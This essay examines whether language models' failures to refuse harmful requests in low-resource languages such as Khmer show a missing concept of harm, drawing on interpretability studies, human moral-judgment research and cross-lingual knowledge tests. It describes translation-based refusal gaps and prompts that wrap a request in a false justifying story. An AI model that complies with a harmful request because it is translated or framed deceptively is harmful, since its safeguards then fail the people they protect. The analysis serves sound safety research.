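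Another commenter objects to treating the model as a single agent, because a language model can produce many characters and the helpful assistant is only one of them. A prompt that brings out a different character does not show that the assistant has bad values. The commenter compares asking whether the model itself is aligned to asking whether the human race is left-handed. The author replies that what matters is whether the model as a whole is safe, and that if alignment were easy, it would also be easy to make the assistant the dominant character. The commenter agrees that nobody has achieved this. The objection could explain a refusal gap if requests in Khmer tended to bring out a less careful character, but nobody in the discussion tests this.

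Several commenters discuss whether a model that breaks a rule might have been deceived. One mentions the novel *Ender's Game*, in which a boy destroys a planet because he believes he is playing a simulation. Another answers that the boy is mistaken about the facts, whereas the models seem to know what they are doing. A third points out that some prompts succeed by giving the model a false story in which helping would be right. Such a story should make no difference to a system with no sense of right and wrong, so its success suggests that the model has absorbed some moral reasoning. But the model might instead have learned which kinds of story usually precede a helpful answer. Deception also cannot explain the gap in refusals between languages, since a faithful translation adds no false story.

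### Competence and performance

Linguists distinguish competence, what a speaker knows, from performance, what the speaker does on a particular occasion. A fluent speaker who says "the keys to the cabinet is missing" has made a slip but still knows English grammar. A failed refusal is likewise performance, and the four-premise argument infers a lack of competence from it.

Beckmann and Queloz describe a model that had a competence but apparently did not always use it. Othello-GPT learned to produce legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Researchers could read the position of every piece from the model's activations, and when they edited the activations to change a piece, the model chose moves that were legal only in the altered position. But in the last few moves of a game, it seemed to rely less on this internal board. The researchers suspected that it switched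 to simpler rules of thumb, which work well enough when few squares are left. Someone who studied only the endgame might conclude that the model had never kept track of the board.

Repeating a test can help to separate a slip from real ignorance. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models sometimes refused a request on one try and answered it on another. Missing knowledge does not come and go between tries, so an unstable link between recognition and refusal would be a more natural explanation. Refusing a request in one language and answering it in another therefore does not by itself prove that the concept is missing. The difference is harder to dismiss as a slip if the model refuses the request ten times out of ten in English and answers it ten times out of ten in Khmer.

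A determined defender could also use the distinction to excuse every failure as a slip, so claims about competence need evidence besides the refusals. One could ask the model in Khmer whether a request is harmful, without asking it to respond to the request. If it answers correctly but still writes the threatening letter when asked, it can recognize the harm. If it answers incorrectly, the cause might still be poor Khmer rather than a missing concept.

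### Understanding only part of a request

The argument works only if "understand" means the same thing in the recognition premise and the comprehension premise. Suppose a tourist knows a few hundred words of Swahili, and someone asks them in Swahili for help with a letter to frighten a neighbour. The tourist catches "letter", "neighbour" and "help" but misses "frighten", and so suggests a polite opening line. This mistake doesn't show that the tourist lacks the concept of a threat.

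If understanding a request means understanding enough to give a relevant answer, the comprehension premise is true of the tourist, but the recognition premise is false. If it means understanding everything that makes the request harmful, the recognition premise becomes much more plausible, but an answer no longer proves that the model understood, since the tourist answered without understanding that much.

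This objection is stronger for vague or useless answers than for detailed harmful ones. A model that missed the point of a request could still write a polite opening line, but not a letter full of effective threats. Compliance rates that count both kinds of answer together don't measure how many failures come from partial understanding.

A model that fully understands the words of a request may still not recognise it as harmful. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch showed that people categorise unusual members of a category more slowly and less accurately, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science recounts. A penguin, for example, is a less obvious bird than a robin. If most of the harmful requests a model has seen were blunt and in English, it may similarly struggle to recognise an unusually formal one in Khmer. The recognition premise would need to be that whoever has the concept *usually*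 recognises a harmful request. A handful of failures would not contradict this weaker premise, although a large and stable gap still might.

### Recognition without refusal

Safety training rewards refusals, whatever the reason behind them. Suppose that all the harmful requests in the training data are in English, and compare two rules that a model might learn from them:

| Request | Refuse if harmful | Refuse if harmful and in English |
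|---|---|---|
| Harmful, English | Refuses | Refuses |
| Harmless, English | Answers | Answers |
| Harmful, Khmer | Refuses | Answers |
| Harmless, Khmer | Answers | Answers |

Only the first two rows occur in training, and both rules give the same result there, so the examples cannot determine which rule the model learns. That depends on other things, such as which rule is easier to build from what the model learned in pretraining. A model that learned the narrower rule has to recognise harm to apply it. It could recognise harm just as well in Khmer and still answer the request. The premise that recognition leads to refusal assumes that the model has learned the broader rule.

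Real models probably don't fit neatly into either column. Beckmann and Queloz describe a language model as a "motley mix" of mechanisms, some sophisticated and others shortcuts, that work in parallel and together produce the output. Worse mechanisms can override a good one. They cite research on syllogisms, arguments in which a conclusion follows from two premises. Researchers found a part of the model that handles the logical form correctly, but the model was still less likely to accept a valid syllogism if its premises were absurd, such as "All apples are vegetations", because other mechanisms responded to the content. Similarly, a model might correctly detect that a Khmer request is harmful, but too weakly to overcome its general tendency to answer questions.

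This picture also makes successful refusals weaker evidence of understanding. Beckmann and Queloz warn that even broad success does not show whether a model relies on a unifying principle or many shortcuts. A model that refuses every harmful request in an English test might be using a concept of harm, a long list of suspicious phrases, or both. Refusal rates alone therefore cannot establish that the concept is present in English or absent in Khmer.

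The reversed gaps that Zhang and colleagues found are a further problem for the four-premise argument. By its reasoning, Grok should have the concept in Bengali and lack it in English, the language with by far the most training text. If a failure in any language showed that the concept was missing everywhere, Grok would have to be refusing in Bengali because of surface patterns that work better there than in English, which is odd if the patterns came from English examples. It seems more likely that Grok recognises at least as much harm in English but for some reason refuses less often.

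### People who judge dilemmas in a foreign language

People are a useful test case because nobody doubts that they have moral concepts. In *Your Morals Depend on Language*, Costa, Foucart and colleagues (2014) asked students about a runaway trolley that is about to kill five people. In the footbridge version, the only way to save them is to push a heavy man off a bridge into the trolley's path. In the switch version, diverting the trolley to another track would save them but kill one person. The 725 students in the main experiment were native speakers of Spanish or English who had learned the other language later. Some read the dilemmas in their native language and others in the foreign one.

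| Would sacrifice one person to save five | Native language | Foreign language |
|---|---|---|
| Footbridge | 18% | 44% |
| Switch | 81% | 80% |

Confusion does not explain the results well. If students had been guessing more often in the foreign language, their answers to the switch dilemma should also have moved towards 50%, but they did not. Costa and colleagues also excluded anyone who rated their own understanding below 50%. On three logic puzzles, 60% of those using a foreign language solved at least one, compared with 47% of the others. Spanish or English culture does not explain the effect either, because Spanish speakers using English and English speakers using Spanish were both more willing to push the man.

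Later research found a smaller and less reliable effect. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables*, combined 46 samples totaling 9,672 people and found an average effect of 0.23 standard deviations. The effect was 0.32 for personal dilemmas like the footbridge, and they found none for impersonal dilemmas or everyday moral judgments. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes another meta-analysis in which the effect on personal dilemmas was below the conventional threshold for a small effect. Hu, Martín-Luengo and Navarrete (2026), in *The Impact of Foreign Language on Meta-Reasoning in Moral Decisions*, found no effect on moral decisions in two preregistered studies, although in the first, people using a foreign language took longer to decide, felt less sure and changed their minds more often.

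Researchers also disagree about the cause. Costa and colleagues think that a foreign language dulls the emotional reaction to pushing someone. *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment* (Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian, 2015) found weaker emotions in a foreign language, but in both dilemmas, and the weaker emotions did not explain the change in judgment. It proposes instead that a foreign language makes it harder to access one's knowledge of norms. Partial understanding may also contribute. In *Are people really less moral in their foreign language?* (Kirova, Tang and Conway, 2023), Russian speakers were less concerned about causing harm when they read the dilemmas in English, but those who reported understanding the English dilemmas better showed more concern. *Not all bilinguals are the same* (Stankovic, Biedermann and Hamamura, 2022) also found that more proficient speakers' judgments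 changed less, but suggests that this may reflect emotional attachment to the language rather than comprehension.

Suppose a student would push the man when the dilemma is posed in Spanish but not when it is posed in English. The student knows in both languages that the man will die, but gives this fact less weight in Spanish. Human judgments can therefore vary with language even when the concept is present. An argument with the same four steps would reach the absurd conclusion that this student has no concept of wrongful killing and has merely learned to react to certain English sentences. It fails at the premise that corresponds to the one about refusal.

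The explanation by Geipel and colleagues most resembles the situation of a language model. Someone who learned a norm mainly through one language may not apply it as readily in another, and models learn to refuse mainly in English. Hu and colleagues describe a study of Italian regional languages that is consistent with this explanation. People chose differently in a regional language such as Venetian than in Italian, although they had learned the regional language in infancy, spoke it about as well and reacted to it just as emotionally. The researchers concluded that the context in which people acquire a language is what matters.

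But the comparison with people fails in several ways. The footbridge dilemma has no agreed answer, and those who push the man do so for a respectable moral reason, to save more lives. No similar reason supports writing a threatening letter. Refusing a plainly harmful request is more like the everyday moral judgments in the analysis by Zhu and colleagues, which did not change with language. None of these studies shows that people will help with an obvious crime when asked in another language.

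The effect in people also depends on whether a language is foreign to them. A model has no native language in the same sense, and if English is the nearest equivalent, Grok's failures run in the opposite direction to the effect in people. Most importantly, we already know from the rest of a student's life that the student has moral concepts, while whether a model has them is the question in dispute. The human results show that a person's judgment can change with language even when the person has the concept, so the four-premise argument is invalid as a general form of reasoning about minds, but they provide no evidence that any model has the concept.

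### What the premises predict about a model's internals

Behaviour alone does not determine which premise fails, but each one has consequences for the model's activations. Suppose that researchers find a harmfulness direction in English, as in the earlier example with scores, and apply it to requests in Khmer:

| Premise | What researchers should find if it is true | What would count against it |
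|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Wherever a model with the concept understands the requests, harmful ones score higher than harmless ones | The model understands Khmer requests and applies the concept well elsewhere, but harmful and harmless Khmer requests get similar scores |
| Refusal | Requests that the model answers have low scores, and equally high scores lead to refusal in every language | Khmer requests that the model answers score as high as English ones that it refuses |
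| Comprehension | A probe can recover the details that make an answered request harmful, such as the aim of frightening the neighbour | A probe can recover the topic (a letter to a neighbour), but not the aim |

The test in the first row is informative only when the harmless requests closely resemble the harmful ones, like the letter of complaint and the threatening letter. If the direction separates the two kinds of request in English but not in Khmer, the model may have a concept limited to English, or it may have learned too little Khmer to apply a general one. If the direction doesn't separate them in English either, the model may have learned only a surface pattern, or the researchers may have found the wrong direction.

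The gap premise is about behaviour, but it too has a consequence for the model's internals. The same parameters process both versions of a request, so any difference in the response that isn't due to random word choice must come from a difference in the activations. Researchers can test whether a weak signal of harm causes the failure by changing the Khmer request's score along the harmfulness direction to that of the English version, leaving the rest of the activation alone. If the model now refuses, the weak signal is a plausible cause. If it still writes the letter, the cause probably lies elsewhere, for example in how later layers turn the recognition of harm into a refusal.

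## Evidence that models share concepts across languages

Harm is a difficult concept to test inside a model, because whether a request is harmful depends on all of its parts. Researchers have learned more from simpler concepts, such as smallness, plural number or a lemon. If a model stored even these separately for each language, a shared concept of harm would be very unlikely. The best evidence comes from causal tests, in which researchers take a concept from text in one language, insert it into the model while it processes text in another, and check whether the output changes as predicted.

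### The opposite of "small" in three languages

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model from October 2024, completes English, French and Chinese versions of a sentence that asks for the opposite of "small".

The model's own neurons (the individual numbers its layers compute) are hard to interpret because each usually plays a part in several unrelated tasks. The team therefore trained a second network, with 30 million features, to reproduce much of what the original layers compute. For each sentence, they recorded which features were active and calculated how strongly each affected the others and the final word. They then discarded the features with little effect and grouped the rest by meaning, which they judged from the texts that activate each feature.

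Claude takes roughly the same steps in all three languages. The word "small", "petit" or "小" activates features for smallness, and the request for an opposite activates features for oppositeness. Together, these activate features for largeness. Other features detect the sentence's language, partly from its opening quotation mark. In the last stage, they steer the output towards the word for "large" in that language.

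The overlap is substantial but incomplete. Of the 27 features in the groups that the team labelled multilingual, 20 were active for all three sentences, but only 10 influenced the answer enough to remain after the discarding step in all three.

To check this account, Lindsey and colleagues went back to the original model and replaced one component at a time:

| Component replaced | Replacement | Output |
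|---|---|---|
| Oppositeness | Synonym features from an English sentence | A synonym of "small" in the language of the sentence |
| Smallness | Heat features from an English sentence | The opposite of "hot" in the language of the sentence |
| Language | Features that track a different language | The opposite of "small" in that different language |

With features taken from an English sentence, the model gave the correct new word in French and in Chinese. If it had separate mechanisms for opposites in those languages, the English features should have had no effect or should have produced English words.

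For the first swap, the team set the synonym features to six times their normal strength, though the swap began to work at about four times. Changes this large can produce misleading results, but random disruption would be unlikely to produce a suitable synonym in three languages. The threshold was also similar in all three, as one would expect if they share the same mechanism.

Two other limitations are more serious. The method gave the team satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. It also can't show how a model directs attention from one word to another. This seems to be how oppositeness turns "small" into "large", so the most interesting step isn't fully explained.

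### Moving a concept between translation prompts

In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) used activation patching, which means copying whole activations from one run of a model to another. Their results therefore don't depend on how anyone identifies or labels features. Their main model was Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta. Each prompt contained five translated words, and the model had to supply a sixth.

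In one experiment, the first prompt asked for a word such as "book" to be put from German into Italian, and the second asked for "lemon" from French into Chinese. The researchers copied the activation at the last token of the first prompt into the same place in the second, one layer at a time. The result, over 200 pairs of prompts, depended on the layer:

| Layer of the copied activation | Most likely output |
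|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | "lemon" in Chinese, as without copying |
| 12 to 16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 17 to 31 | "book" in Italian |

The model apparently determines the output language a few layers before the concept. In the middle row, the language has changed but the concept has not.

To do the reverse, Dumas and colleagues copied the activation at the last token of the word to be translated, from an early layer through all the later ones. The model then produced "book" in Chinese, although the prompt about the book contained no Chinese. The activation could still have held a German-specific representation of "book", which the model knows how to translate into Chinese.

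Averaging activations across languages can distinguish these possibilities. If activations had only two numbers, the first for the concept and the second for the language, "book" might be (4, 1) in German, (4, 2) in Dutch and (4, 6) in Russian. The average, (4, 3), preserves the 4 that represents the concept. But if each language had its own unrelated code for "book", such as (4, 1), (−2, 3) and (1, −4), the average would be (1, 0), which need not mean anything.

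Dumas and colleagues found that averaging the activations for a concept over five prompts with different input and output languages raised the probability of the right Chinese word. Averaging over several prompts with the same two languages did not raise it, so the benefit came from mixing languages. Averaging across languages also helped in five other models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. When the researchers inserted an average into a prompt that asked for a dictionary definition, Llama 2 defined the concept about as well as when it was given the word itself, or better.

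One weakness is that Chinese was both the language of the answer and one of the five input languages. Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, removed this problem by averaging only over languages that did not appear in the prompt they altered, and they also left out English. They tested 398 nouns at 26 points during the training of EuroLLM-1.7B, a small model trained mainly on European languages. For most language pairs, inserting the average produced the right word at least as often as asking for a translation. This was already true early in training, so the model does not seem to learn separate concepts for each language first and merge them later.

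Körner and colleagues also had native speakers examine the outputs and found that some of the improvement has little to do with better translation. The French "avocat" means both "lawyer" and "avocado". Asked for the English word, the model answered "avocado", but with the averaged activation it answered "attorney", because few other languages use one word for both. Averaging can therefore help by removing an ambiguity, which may account for part of the benefit that Dumas and colleagues reported, but this still requires the languages to share a representation of lawyers.

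The method worked less well for rare words. With French and Spanish prompts, inserting the average produced more errors on the least frequent nouns than ordinary translation did. The gains were largest when the output language was English, smaller for Chinese and smallest for Russian. Some languages are evidently better connected to the shared concepts than others.

### Grammatical concepts

Grammatical concepts such as gender and tense are harder to match across languages than concrete nouns, because they are more abstract and languages express them in very different ways. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) looked for these concepts in two open models, Llama-3-8B, which was trained mostly on English text, and Aya-23-8B, which was designed for 23 languages.

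The researchers broke down each model's middle-layer activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds an activation from a small number of components. They then trained a probe for each grammatical concept in each of the 23 languages and listed the 32 features that most influenced it. The lists for different languages overlapped by up to 50%, measured as the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either. At 50%, two lists of 32 share about 21 features. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. The overlap was mostly similar in the two models, so sharing does not seem to require a balanced mix of languages.

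Removing every feature that appeared on the lists of at least two languages cut the probes' average accuracy on Llama 3 to 61%, which Brinkmann and colleagues describe as near chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features cut accuracy to 64%. This shows what the probes rely on, but the model might rely on something else.

The researchers fixed a single shared feature at an unusual value while Llama 3 translated between English, French, German and Turkish. This often changed a singular into a plural, or the present tense into the past, and rarely altered other grammatical properties. For some concepts, one feature was not enough. Some interventions produced nonsense, and the researchers had to tune the strength for each concept and language. Some features with a strong effect on a probe also had little effect on the model's writing.

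*The Same but Different* compared how models handle grammar in English and Chinese and likewise found evidence that they use the same circuit when the two languages share a grammatical process.

### How much overlap there is, and where

The causal tests cover a few carefully chosen concepts. To see how often languages share features in ordinary text, Lindsey and colleagues recorded which features were active anywhere in a paragraph and in its translation. Suppose an English paragraph activates 100 features and its French translation activates 100, with 40 in common. Together they activate 160 different features, so the overlap is 40/160, or 25%. The team calculated this overlap for paragraphs on many topics in English, French and Chinese, and for unrelated paragraphs as a baseline.

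Overlap was low in the first and last layers, higher in the middle, and grew with the size of the model. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model.

Some of this overlap could come from names, numbers or related words rather than meaning. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) raises this possibility for its own measurements, which show especially close alignment between languages of the same family. This explains the effect of model size less well, because the improvement in Haiku was especially large for English–Chinese and French–Chinese, pairs that do not share a writing system.

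Models differ in how much they share concepts across languages. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) measured how much English and Mandarin texts activate the same concepts, using mismatched pairs of texts as a control. The overlap beyond that control was close to zero in GPT-2, which was trained almost entirely on English, and higher in the multilingual Llama and Qwen models.

In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained four 12-layer models of the same design on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, varying the share of English from 90% down to 20%. They trained a fifth model on equal amounts of the other four languages and no English. To keep the tokenizer from favouring English, they built it from equal amounts of text in each language.

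They gave each feature a multilingual score based on how evenly its activity is spread over the languages. If a proportion p of a feature's activity falls in a given language, the score is

H = −Σ p log p

summed over the five languages and divided by its largest possible value, log 5. A feature that is active in only one language scores 0. One that is equally active in two languages scores 0.43, and one that is equally active in all five scores 1.

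In all the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell towards the end. The curve looked the same whether English made up most of the data, a fifth of it or none. A one-billion-parameter Llama model also showed this pattern. Models with four layers did not, so a model may need more layers to develop it.

These curves show that the middle layers are about equally multilingual under every mixture, but not that the concepts themselves are the same in every model. The overlap between features specific to other languages and English ones rose from 77% to 84% as the English share grew. Harrasse and colleagues also ran a causal test on the last layers, replacing the features that mark one language with those of another. This made words in the new language much more likely, although getting the right word usually took further changes.

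### Neutral concepts or English in disguise

Researchers disagree about whether the shared middle layers are neutral between languages or work in a form of English. The dispute began with *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024), which used a technique called the logit lens to study Llama 2, a family of models whose training data were 89.7% English. A model normally turns only its last-layer activation into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens applies the same conversion to an earlier layer, which shows what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer.

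When the largest Llama 2 model translated a French word such as "fleur" into Chinese, the lens showed no clear answer in layers 1 to 40. In layers 41 to 70, the most likely answer was the English word "flower". The Chinese word became the most likely answer only in the last ten layers. This looks as if the model translates French into English and then into Chinese.

Wendler and colleagues draw a more cautious conclusion. They calculated that most of a middle-layer activation is irrelevant to predicting the next word, so an activation that yields "flower" contains much more than an English word. They suggest that the model works with concepts, and that these lie closer to English words than to words in other languages because the model was trained on so much English. For example, suppose the shared concept of a flower is (3, 1), the English word lies along (1, 0) and the Chinese word along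 (0.6, 0.8). The concept scores 3 for English and 2.6 for Chinese, so the lens outputs the English word, even if French, German and Chinese text all produce exactly the same concept.

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, argue for a stronger role for English. They had four models write 720 sentences each and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in earlier layers. When Llama-3.1-70B wrote in French about a boat on a lake, "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared before "eau", "lac" and "soleil". Small grammatical words such as "du" and "le" had no English precursor. The share of Mandarin words that passed through English differed between models:

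| Model | Mandarin words preceded by their English equivalent |
|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 71% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 55% |
| Aya-23-35B | 41% |

Aya, which had the most multilingual training, relied on English least.

Schut and colleagues also ran a causal test. For topics such as animals, they computed a direction from sentences in each language, then added it to the activations to make the model write about that topic. Directions computed from English worked best even when the output was in another language. They argue that directions from every language would work equally well if the concepts were language-neutral.

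Another explanation is that the models know English best, so English sentences give the cleanest estimate of a concept that is nonetheless shared. The results of Körner and colleagues fit this explanation better. They compared activations from English alone with averages over other languages. For output in Chinese and Russian, English did no better than the averages and sometimes did worse. However, their model had much less English in its training data than Llama 2, so each finding may hold for its own model.

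Part of the disagreement comes from the tools. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, applied different methods to the same activations, using up to 12 models and 27 languages. Methods that convert an activation into words, such as the logit lens, detected more English than a method that identifies which language's activations it most resembles. The second method also showed languages mixing earlier. The gap was widest in moderately multilingual models such as Llama 3.1. In the most multilingual models, both approaches detected little English. Bayazit and colleagues conclude that neither directly reveals the language a model works in.

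Some of the English that appears in the middle layers may reflect the choice of output language rather than the concepts. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) reports that these layers first favour English and other well-resourced languages in the Latin alphabet, whatever the target language. In a translation from English to Norwegian Nynorsk, the probability of common English function words rose from 1% at layer 16 to 47% at layer 22, then fell to 3% by layer 33. When the target was Russian, the probability of Cyrillic letters stayed at 10% or below until layer 23 and reached 97% by layer 33. English was also the source language in these examples, which may explain some of the effect, but activation patching and the logit lens gave similar results.

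Lindsey and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about Claude. The concepts in its middle layers are multilingual, but the features for largeness have stronger direct connections to the English words "large" and "big" than to their equivalents in other languages. Output in other languages depends more on additional features that select the language, so English is the default. Harrasse and colleagues trained a model without English, and its middle layers still developed representations shared across languages.

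The languages a model learns can still influence the concepts they share. *Double Trouble* (2026) trained 40 models to isolate the effect of learning a second language alongside English. The choice of second language changed where English concepts such as "wedding dress" fell on various scales of meaning, even after the researchers had aligned the models' representations.

Some models also translate into English explicitly. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) studied agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, in this case including a translator. Removing the translator made the agents' actions less consistent across languages, and the effect was larger for models that used it more. Using a translator is a different process from anything in the middle layers, but the result suggests that going through English can help a model treat the same task alike in different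 languages.

### Why an English-centred space still counts against surface patterns

The French "fleur" and the Chinese "花" share no spelling or script, so a model that maps both to the same English-like representation has connected them by something other than a surface pattern. Relying on an English-like representation is compatible with understanding other languages, just as a person who silently translates German into English before answering still understands the German.

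The surface-pattern view could still be right if the model converts a Khmer request into something like English, then checks it against a list of suspicious English phrases. But this makes failures in Khmer harder to explain. If the conversion works well, the request should trigger the same refusal as the English version. A failure caused by bad conversion reflects the model's poor Khmer and is little evidence about its concept of harm.

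The defender could still say that the conversion keeps the meaning but loses the exact phrases on the list. If so, the model should also fail to refuse when someone rewords the request in English. Testing English rewordings would help show whether the failure comes from the change in wording or from a problem with Khmer.

This evidence shows that a network trained mostly on English can learn more than patterns peculiar to English text. That removes one reason to doubt that models have a shared concept of harm, but it doesn't prove that they have one. Whether harm has a shared direction and whether that direction leads to refusal are separate questions.

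### What the tests leave out

Nearly all the causal tests use single words, grammar or simple facts, and even simple facts sometimes fail to carry over from one language to another. To recognise that a letter is threatening, a model has to combine its wording, its recipient and its likely effect. A model could share the concepts of "letter" and "neighbour" across languages but combine them better in some languages than in others. Dumas and colleagues acknowledge that more complex concepts might behave differently. They also did not test concepts that belong mainly to one language, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods. Many concepts related to harm, such as local slurs, also belong mainly to one language.

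Most of the languages in these experiments have plenty of text. Chinese made up only 0.13% of Llama 2's training data, but that was still 2.6 billion of its two trillion tokens. A language with Khmer's share of Common Crawl, 0.009%, would have about 180 million tokens in the same training run. Körner and colleagues came closest to testing a language with almost no data when they studied Swahili and Welsh, which were not in EuroLLM's training data. The model largely failed to translate words to or from either. It had shared concepts for its other languages, but these were little help because it couldn't connect Swahili words to them.

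The methods may also exaggerate sharing. Brinkmann and colleagues trained their autoencoders mainly on English text, so a concept that appears only in Turkish might have no feature of its own. It would then be in the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to rebuild, and a comparison of features would miss it. They checked that the autoencoders also rebuilt activations from other languages well, which limits the problem but does not rule it out. Harrasse and colleagues avoided much of it by using equal amounts of activations from each language. A method could also understate sharing by splitting one shared concept into an English feature and a French one.

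Averaging across languages has a similar bias, because it tends to cancel whatever is specific to one language. If a model can produce the right word from the average, the shared part of the concept is enough for that task, but the model may still rely on the language-specific part when it processes ordinary text. Schut and colleagues suggest, following Brinkmann and colleagues, that a model can encode a concept in a shared form without using that form when it writes.

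## Concepts and knowledge that do not carry over between languages

A model can use the same features for "small" in English and Chinese and still answer the same question differently in the two languages. Researchers measure how often this happens by asking a model the same questions in several languages and checking whether the answers agree. Accuracy scores don't measure this agreement, because a model that answers half the questions correctly in English and half in Hungarian may be right about the same questions in both languages or about different ones.

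### Measuring agreement

Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2023), in *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, used thousands of fill-in-the-blank questions, each with about ten possible answers. The model ranks the answers by probability, and a score called RankC measures how similar its rankings are in two languages. For every j, RankC takes the top j answers in each language and calculates the share that appear in both lists. It then averages these shares with weights proportional to e^(N−j), where N is the number of possible answers, so agreement near the top of the rankings counts most.

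Suppose a model has to name the capital of China. It ranks the answers Beijing, Shanghai, Paris in English and Shanghai, Beijing, Paris in Hungarian. The top answers differ (an overlap of 0), but the top two and the top three contain the same cities (an overlap of 1 each). The weights for the top one, top two and top three are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the score is 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33.

This calculation does not use the correct answer. Qi and colleagues count a shared mistake as agreement because it suggests that the model uses the same knowledge in both languages.

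BLOOM-3b, a small open model, averaged only 25% agreement between its answer rankings across pairs of languages. Random rankings of ten answers would score about 16%. Larger versions of BLOOM were more accurate, but a fivefold increase in size raised agreement by only about two points. In a small follow-up experiment, a new fact edited into a model in English carried over only to languages in which the model's answers already agreed closely with its English ones.

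### Three explanations for a disagreement

When a model answers a question correctly in English but gives a different answer in Hindi, its knowledge of the fact may not be connected to Hindi. It may also have the knowledge but fail to retrieve it when asked in Hindi. Or both answers may be right, for example if the question is about speed limits and the model assumes a different country in each language. Concepts can also legitimately differ. A typical breakfast is different in Japan and England, and similarly, some requests in safety tests lose their threatening tone in translation.

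Each explanation calls for a different test:

| Explanation | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The knowledge is missing | Ask repeatedly, with hints and time to reason | The model never does better than guessing |
| The model has the knowledge but doesn't retrieve it | Add a hint that doesn't contain the answer | The right answer appears |
| The answer properly differs | Name the country, or ask native speakers which answers are right | The disagreement disappears, or speakers accept both answers |

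### Facts documented in only one language

A model may have learned that Paris is the capital of France separately in every language, so consistent answers on translated tests don't show that knowledge carried over from one language to another. In *Crosslingual Capabilities and Knowledge Barriers in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid this problem by mixing languages within a single multiple-choice question. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81.8% to 68.6%. But models also tended to avoid options in a foreign language, regardless of their content. When the researchers translated only one wrong option, accuracy rose above the English level. The drop therefore probably overstates the gap in knowledge.

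Chua and colleagues also trained several open models a little further on Wikipedia text that switched between five languages. A keyword search found nothing about Harry Potter in this text, yet the models' scores on a Harry Potter quiz went up, even in languages that the extra training did not include. The models presumably became better at using facts they already had. But their English scores also rose, so some of the gain may have come from getting better at quizzes in general.

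A cleaner test uses facts that a model has probably seen in only one language. *ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) contains 384 questions based on Wikipedia articles that exist in only one of 12 languages. For example, of the 12 Wikipedias, only the German one has an article on Tobias Meister, the actor who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German. The best model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, answered about 41% of the questions correctly in both the original language and another one. Among questions it got right in the original language, it got 65% right in the others. This share ranged from 23.5% for Portuguese facts in Japanese to 100% for German facts in Indonesian.

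To find out why facts failed to carry over, Goldman and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash increasingly helpful hints. Without a hint, 62.3% of the facts it knew in the original language carried over. Naming the original language raised this to 70.0%, and adding the title of the Wikipedia article raised it to 75.8%. When the prompt included the article itself, still in the original language, 96.0% carried over.

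The last result shows that the model could read the article in one language and answer in another, so weak comprehension explains few of the failures. The improvement from naming the language is good evidence of a retrieval problem, because the word "German" doesn't reveal who dubs Brad Pitt. The title is a less reliable hint because, in this example, it is the answer.

Names seem to be a common obstacle. *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (2026) found that accuracy was 13% lower when the question and the fact were in languages with different scripts. A model may have learned about a Serbian monastery under its Cyrillic name but fail to connect the English spelling with it. Starting the model's reasoning with the name in its original language improved performance most on questions that crossed scripts.

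Retrieval can fail within a single language too. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) estimates that leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro store 95–98% of the facts it tested but cannot directly recall 26–34% of them. With time to think, they fail on only 11–12%. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) also improved recall by having models explore a question in several languages before answering. Their answers became more consistent than the gain in accuracy alone would explain.

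### Reasoning carries over better than facts

The share that Goldman and colleagues report can be low even when language makes no difference. If a model gets a question right on half its tries in every language, the share will be 50%. Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?* by asking each question ten times per language and fitting a line to the success rates. A score of 80 means that if the model always gets a question right in the original language, it gets it right on about 80% of tries in the others.

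The team tested 20 models on the *ECLeKTic* facts, academic multiple-choice questions and school mathematics. The last two were originally in English.

| Model | Local facts | Academic questions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.6 | 98.8 | 99.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal thinking | 74.2 | 93.5 | 96.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 82.2 | 90.6 | 97.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 73.5 | 89.3 | 97.3 |
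| Gemma 3 27B | 63.8 | 77.2 | 95.3 |

Mathematics carries over almost completely, even though the test includes Swahili, Telugu and Bengali. Local facts carry over much less well, and script makes a clear difference only for them. Across all models, the average score for facts was 79.1 between languages with the same script and 61.7 between languages with different scripts.

More thinking helped Gemini most with facts, which again points to retrieval. About 95% of its thinking was in English, whatever the language of the question, but Bajpai and colleagues did not see it translate whole questions into English first.

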